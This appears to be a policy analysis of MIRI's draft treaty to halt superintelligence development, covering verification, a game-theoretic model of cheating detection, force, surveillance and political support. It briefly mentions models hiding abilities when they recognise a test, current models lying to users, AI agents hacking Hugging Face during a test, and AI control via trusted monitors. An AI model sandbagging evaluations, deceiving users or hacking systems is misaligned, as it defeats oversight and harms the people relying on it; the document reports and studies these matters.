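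Scher catalogues 28 possible methods of detecting or preventing banned research and ranks them informally by cost and benefit, but does not test them. For secret projects, Scher relies most on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. One model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which offers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. By contrast, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection.

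Scher prefers automated review of known AI companies' code and of the work their models do, with people looking only at suspicious cases. Scher also values the draft's check for unfamiliar methods in declared training runs. A small secret team might discover something useful, but it would struggle to exploit the discovery on the world's largest clusters without revealing it.

However, research needs much less compute than frontier training. Scher cites a 2025 analysis in which Peter Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight is half the number the draft would let anyone keep undeclared, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. In the supporters' favour, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important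 innovations show their full benefit only at scale. A secret team could therefore have promising ideas without knowing which would work at scale.

The hardest case is a secret data centre large enough to test ideas and then train on the results, since none of the checks on declared chips would cover it. Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be, and that uncertainty deserves some weight because Scher is the first-named author of MIRI's draft.

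### Plan A and the shrinking response time

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would rely more on openness. Its *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario called Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, let AI advance under joint supervision to the level of top human experts in 2035, and pause there until 2040. Each side declares its compute, lets inspectors count its chips, trains only in audited clusters and makes its research transparent. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes the research transparency because people could find out which work is dangerous and then stop doing it.

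*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. The initial verification hardware would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. The summary also argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones. That argument works only while the transparent projects are advancing, because during a pause even a slow covert project can catch up.

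Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a leading country would have to respond if a follower cheated on a pause. In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind when both countries pause. If it then cheats, it takes about 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is longer than the original lead because 81% of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

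The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but Gan assumes that both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips and moves faster. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

The other country has to discover the project within that time. If inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of *m* per month and have *w* months to do it, they succeed with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. With these payoffs, cheating is not worthwhile if inspectors would catch at least 32% of attempts in time, which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. A smaller *w* therefore requires a higher *m*, which raises the cost.

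Each country gains 1.5 from restraint compared with a race, and will not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost, this limits *m* to about 0.056 detections per month, which is enough only while *w* is at least 6.9 months. The time to respond falls below that in month 18.9 of the pause. The date moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
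|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Two months' delay in responding | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

The example assumes a 36-month pause, while Plan A's would last 60 months. If the monitoring cost is halved, cooperation in the example effectively lasts the full 36 months, because a project started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the pause ended.

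These dates are not forecasts, since Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and that the other national values are illustrative too. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in the main example the leader would still reach the final level of capability first after restarting. The mechanism is more useful than the dates. It depends on growth in compute, so it would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing and nobody found better methods. MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council cap chip production but does not require it to, and Gan's result is a good reason to make the cap compulsory. Under Plan A, if the deal broke down, each side could instead destroy the compute the other had added since signing, either with remote kill switches or because the new data centres were in third countries.

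Deterring cheating also takes less detection than preventing it. Catching 32% of attempts may be enough to deter a government, but one that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Someone who believes that one success could kill everyone would want that chance to be much lower. By Gan's formula, reducing it to 10% would take 0.19 detections per month even at the start of the pause, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

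### Fixing an end date

A halt that inspectors can maintain for only a few years needs a plan for what happens next. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared the exit terms of earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty, and the exit terms mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

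Finke assumes a compute cap agreed by China and the NATO countries, which cannot switch off one another's chips. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The end of a fixed term is easy to verify but is little evidence that AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is better evidence but harder to measure, so Finke leaves the exact test until later. This seems sensible given how little anyone knows now, but it means the halt could end because negotiations failed.

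Finke would let a country withdraw with four months' notice, compared with a year in MIRI's draft. The shorter period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, and would let members respond if an outsider began to catch up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Finke acknowledges that a compute cap alone does not stop progress. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, then after five years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is 24 times PauseAI's limit. A five-year term with no limits on research would therefore slow progress rather than halt it, and the organisation would be drawing up its conditions for much stronger models than those that existed at the start.

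### Would MIRI's draft still work?

In November 2025 MIRI believed that its draft could hold off ASI, as far as the technical side went, if states adopted it straight away. It warned that advances in capabilities or methods could weaken the draft. For example, controls on training would no longer be enough if a trained model could substantially automate AI research. MIRI cited forecasts that put the automation of AI research between 2028 and 2033.

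That point now looks much closer. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. If the forecast is right, Plan A's 2029 agreement would be about two years too late to precede automated research.

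Downloadable models make the timing worse. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. On either estimate, once a closed model that can do AI research was released, governments would have well under a year before anybody could copy a similar one. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so small undeclared clusters would matter more than they did in 2025.

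Chip controls could still help, because automated researchers have to test their ideas, and thousands of copies would compete for the same scarce chips. If experiments are the main bottleneck, limits on compute would slow automated research too. Otherwise, a hidden cluster could make rapid progress with few or no human experts, leaving inspectors with few or no researchers and informants to interview. Scher notes that there is no public answer to how severe the experiment bottleneck is.

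As written, the draft probably no longer meets its own standard. To do so, it would need strict controls on what existing models do, such as automated checks for banned research or a list of approved models. Scher considers both and finds that people might fool the checks, that nobody can reliably prove what a model is unable to do, and that neither method works on chips that inspectors haven't found. Even so, a register of chips and a cap on training would slow development, though nobody can currently estimate by how much.

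### Tests that could narrow the disagreement

Governments could test several of these points before agreeing to any halt. MIRI recommends pilot projects using satellite data and public sources, and its staged path includes joint tests by the United States and China. In one test, one country's engineers could run an undisclosed mix of work in a data centre while the other country's inspectors tried to spot the prohibited training. The measured error rate and cost would replace the invented values for monitoring in Gan's model. Secure monitoring built into chips could make inspections cheaper, but MIRI expects it to take another two to five years to develop.

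A few cooperating countries could also compare sales records with a physical count of their chips. The smaller the unexplained gap, the stronger the case for MIRI's disputed view that governments can find nearly all the chips. AI companies could help answer the bottleneck question by giving groups of automated researchers different amounts of compute and publishing how much progress each group made.

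Secret data centres are harder to test for. A trial at a declared site reveals nothing about undeclared ones, and intelligence agencies are unlikely to tell a rival how good they are at finding them.

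## Should states agree to a halt, and will they?

Even if inspectors could verify a halt, states might decide that it would require them to give up too much. Critics object to the use of force and surveillance in MIRI's draft, and many people who take the danger seriously think a milder plan would be enough. Governments have so far shown much more interest in overseeing AI than in stopping it.

### Force

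Yudkowsky wrote in a 2023 *TIME* essay that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Article XII of the draft agreement sets out when and how they could use such force. Any party with credible evidence that someone is building ASI or is about to may take Protective Actions, even against a country that never joined. It should first try trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but may skip these in an emergency. It may then sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military means.

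The response must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it to take territory or change a regime. The attacker must publish its targets and what would make it stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards, and the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the council would at least have reported its review to all the parties.

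The legal basis for using force is weak. Article XII cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing. The parties could not fix this through their own treaty, because the Charter overrides other treaties and a treaty does not bind countries that stay out. The Security Council could authorise force, but any of its five permanent members could veto that.

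MIRI's precedents for using force include Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states sometimes use force against a technology they fear. They are poor evidence that using force to stop AI development would be safe, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. The two countries most able to build ASI do, so a threat of force is less credible against them than against countries less able to build it.

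MIRI replies that the threat of force usually backs such agreements anyway, and that writing it down makes the incentives clear and allows limits on its misuse. A government that knows which actions could provoke force should be less likely to take them by mistake. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, which MIRI hopes is quick enough for other states to wait for a ruling.

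Whether this lowers the risk of war depends on what governments would do without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage each other's ASI projects regardless. If they are right, agreed limits are an improvement. But if governments would not otherwise attack anyone over AI, Article XII gives them a new reason to.

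Other critics could fairly complain that the draft is too weak for the threat it describes. It lets countries keep their largest data centres. At half their peak 16-bit rate, 100,000 H100s would pass the Strict Threshold in under six hours and reach 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about 23 days. A government that expelled the inspectors might finish a training run of that size before other countries had agreed on sanctions. MIRI concedes that the time to react may be too short, and says that if countries dismantled the chips and their supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more. It chose the more permissive version to make agreement more likely and keep existing AI in use. That is a sensible political compromise, but it would leave other countries little time to respond by any means except force.

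### Surveillance and concentrated power

The draft would give governments considerable power over their own citizens, which they could use to silence troublesome computer scientists. Governments would know where the large computing clusters are and what runs on them, and could track who employs AI researchers. Penalties for banned research would have to be harsh enough to deter it, and a footnote suggests treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity. Officials could also change which research is banned without amending the agreement.

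One of the safeguards could backfire. A researcher's home state may oversee interviews by foreign inspectors, to prevent misconduct. In an authoritarian country, that would make it dangerous for researchers to report their own government.

MIRI accepts that governments could abuse these powers but thinks the race is much more dangerous. It says that on the current path, a private company would probably build ASI with minimal public oversight, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. It adds that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. It also says that narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control would reduce the risk of abuse.

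This comparison assumes that somebody builds an *aligned* superintelligence, since a misaligned one would leave nobody in control. MIRI thinks developers are not on track to do that, so the argument should be most persuasive to people who are more optimistic about alignment. But those people could instead support letting companies continue under strict public control. The halt also does little to stop governments from using today's models for surveillance and propaganda, which MIRI itself counts among the dangers.

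The surveillance seems tolerable while it covers big data centres and a few thousand specialists. If better training methods meant inspectors had to look for ever smaller clusters, the case against it would become much stronger.

### Would a milder plan be enough?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposes a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A government that thinks the danger is remote could sign without expecting to give up much, since it would not expect a pause.

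MIRI's point about unpredictable abilities applies here too, because auditors may find a dangerous ability only after training, when someone could already steal or misuse the model. A model that recognises a test may also hide its abilities. Supporters can answer that a treaty states will sign is better than a stricter one they won't, and that the institutes would be useful if a full halt became necessary. The proposal's value depends largely on whether the institutes would stop a leading company on uncertain evidence.

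Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI down by law without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The reasons given are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. The proposed American legislation has five parts:

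- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators working inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

One suggestion is to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The government could also block training or releases. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety but keep its export controls.

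The 90-day wait addresses a danger that also worries MIRI: AI speeding up AI research. But Raschka estimated that the best closed models are only about that far ahead of the best downloadable model, which is Chinese. A law that bound only American companies could use up that lead, although Chinese developers would also have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. From MIRI's point of view, a few months per model is far too little if alignment takes decades. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. So the main disagreement is about how hard alignment is, and Amodei has an obvious financial interest in the more optimistic answer.

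A short pause might also be enough if AI could do much of the alignment research. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked toward this until the company disbanded the team, and Anthropic still does. MIRI grants that the approach might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious, but calls it an "irresponsible gamble". It worries that a system good enough for the job might already be dangerous, and points out that the systems would have to be either aligned already or controllable enough to do useful work against their own aims.

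Researchers working on AI control are trying to achieve the second of these, for example by having a weaker but more trusted model check the work. Researchers could also use today's models during a halt, though the work AI can't do would limit how much that helped. If AI did four-fifths of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go five times as fast, and a two-year halt would produce ten years' worth. The slow part would probably be deciding whether a method will still work on ASI, which nobody can safely test in advance.

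### Who supports a ban

Legislators in Britain and the United States have proposed outright bans. On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

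ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded, published the letter. In December 2025 *The Guardian* had reported that more than 100 parliamentarians supported the group's milder call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The government opposed Sobel's bill. Stan reported in September that the bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but backbench bills of this kind rarely become law without government support.

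Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the American bill on 23 September. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and require that department to pursue international agreements on a ban.

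The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. MIRI notes that current models already lie to their users, so, read literally, the ban could cover products on sale today. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Its head has called for a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

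Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects this to improve the chances of AI legislation in general. A ban would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

Polls show broader support, but the wording matters. In a YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% supported a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure combines support for a permanent ban with support for a conditional one. Both sponsors campaign for limits on AI, and neither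 result shows whether people would support a halt that delayed new medicines or led to air strikes.

### Who supports pacing or oversight

People inside the AI companies have mostly asked for the ability to slow down. In the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, but did not ask for a halt (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, also without calling for a halt (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

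*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that companies need no permission from the government to slow down. Sacks later called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford audits that might ruin a small competitor. But a company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, and an agreement among them to slow down together could break antitrust law, so the companies can sincerely want a law that also helps them.

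Most governments that want to act have chosen oversight. During the UN General Assembly in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

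Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web noted that the call sets no common risk limits and that the United States and China did not sign. On 30 November the British prime minister's office announced that Burnham would use the 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The MPs and peers had wanted Burnham to use the presidency to pursue a ban.

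ControlAI clearly played a part in the British letter, but no comparable evidence links the protests to the UN speeches or the companies' change of position. Recent incidents are at least as plausible a cause. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, notes that a UN-backed scientific panel issued its warning after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI.

### What Washington and Beijing say

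No halt along MIRI's lines can work without the US and China. At the UN in September, Trump rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two leaders also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*).

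*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trump as intending to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Days later, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Mills also reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". But governments can keep AI under what they consider human control and still build ever stronger systems. China sounds more open to international rules, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, though much of the proposal concerned development and wider access.

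The incident channel resembles one of the early steps in MIRI's staged path, and rivals that can talk during an emergency are less likely to misread each other. But the channel is just as useful to two countries that intend to keep racing. By early December 2026, pacing and oversight had real support, but support for a halt came mainly from campaigners, backbenchers and part of the public.

### What would settle these disputes

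Governments could run war games in which officials face the same AI crisis with and without Article XII's rules on force. If the rules led to fewer strikes, that would support MIRI's reply. The UN General Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on whether self-defence can justify using force to stop the training of a model.

The dispute over power depends on details that a national pilot could test. A country could set up a chip register and a narrow list of banned research, let independent courts hear appeals, and publish how often officials exceeded their authority. Success in a democracy would be weak evidence of how an authoritarian government would use the same powers.

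To test the milder plans, auditors could publish forecasts of a new model's dangerous abilities before its training starts. Consistently accurate forecasts would weaken MIRI's argument against waiting. Researchers could also plant hidden flaws in models and measure how many of them AI systems find and repair without help. Good results would make a short pause more attractive, though they would not show that the same methods work on artificial superintelligence.

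Concessions will be better evidence of political will than statements. If the United States and China let each other's inspectors into even one large data centre, or named a limit on training that both would accept, a halt would become a subject for negotiation. Pollsters could meanwhile ask whether people still want a halt after hearing what they would have to give up.
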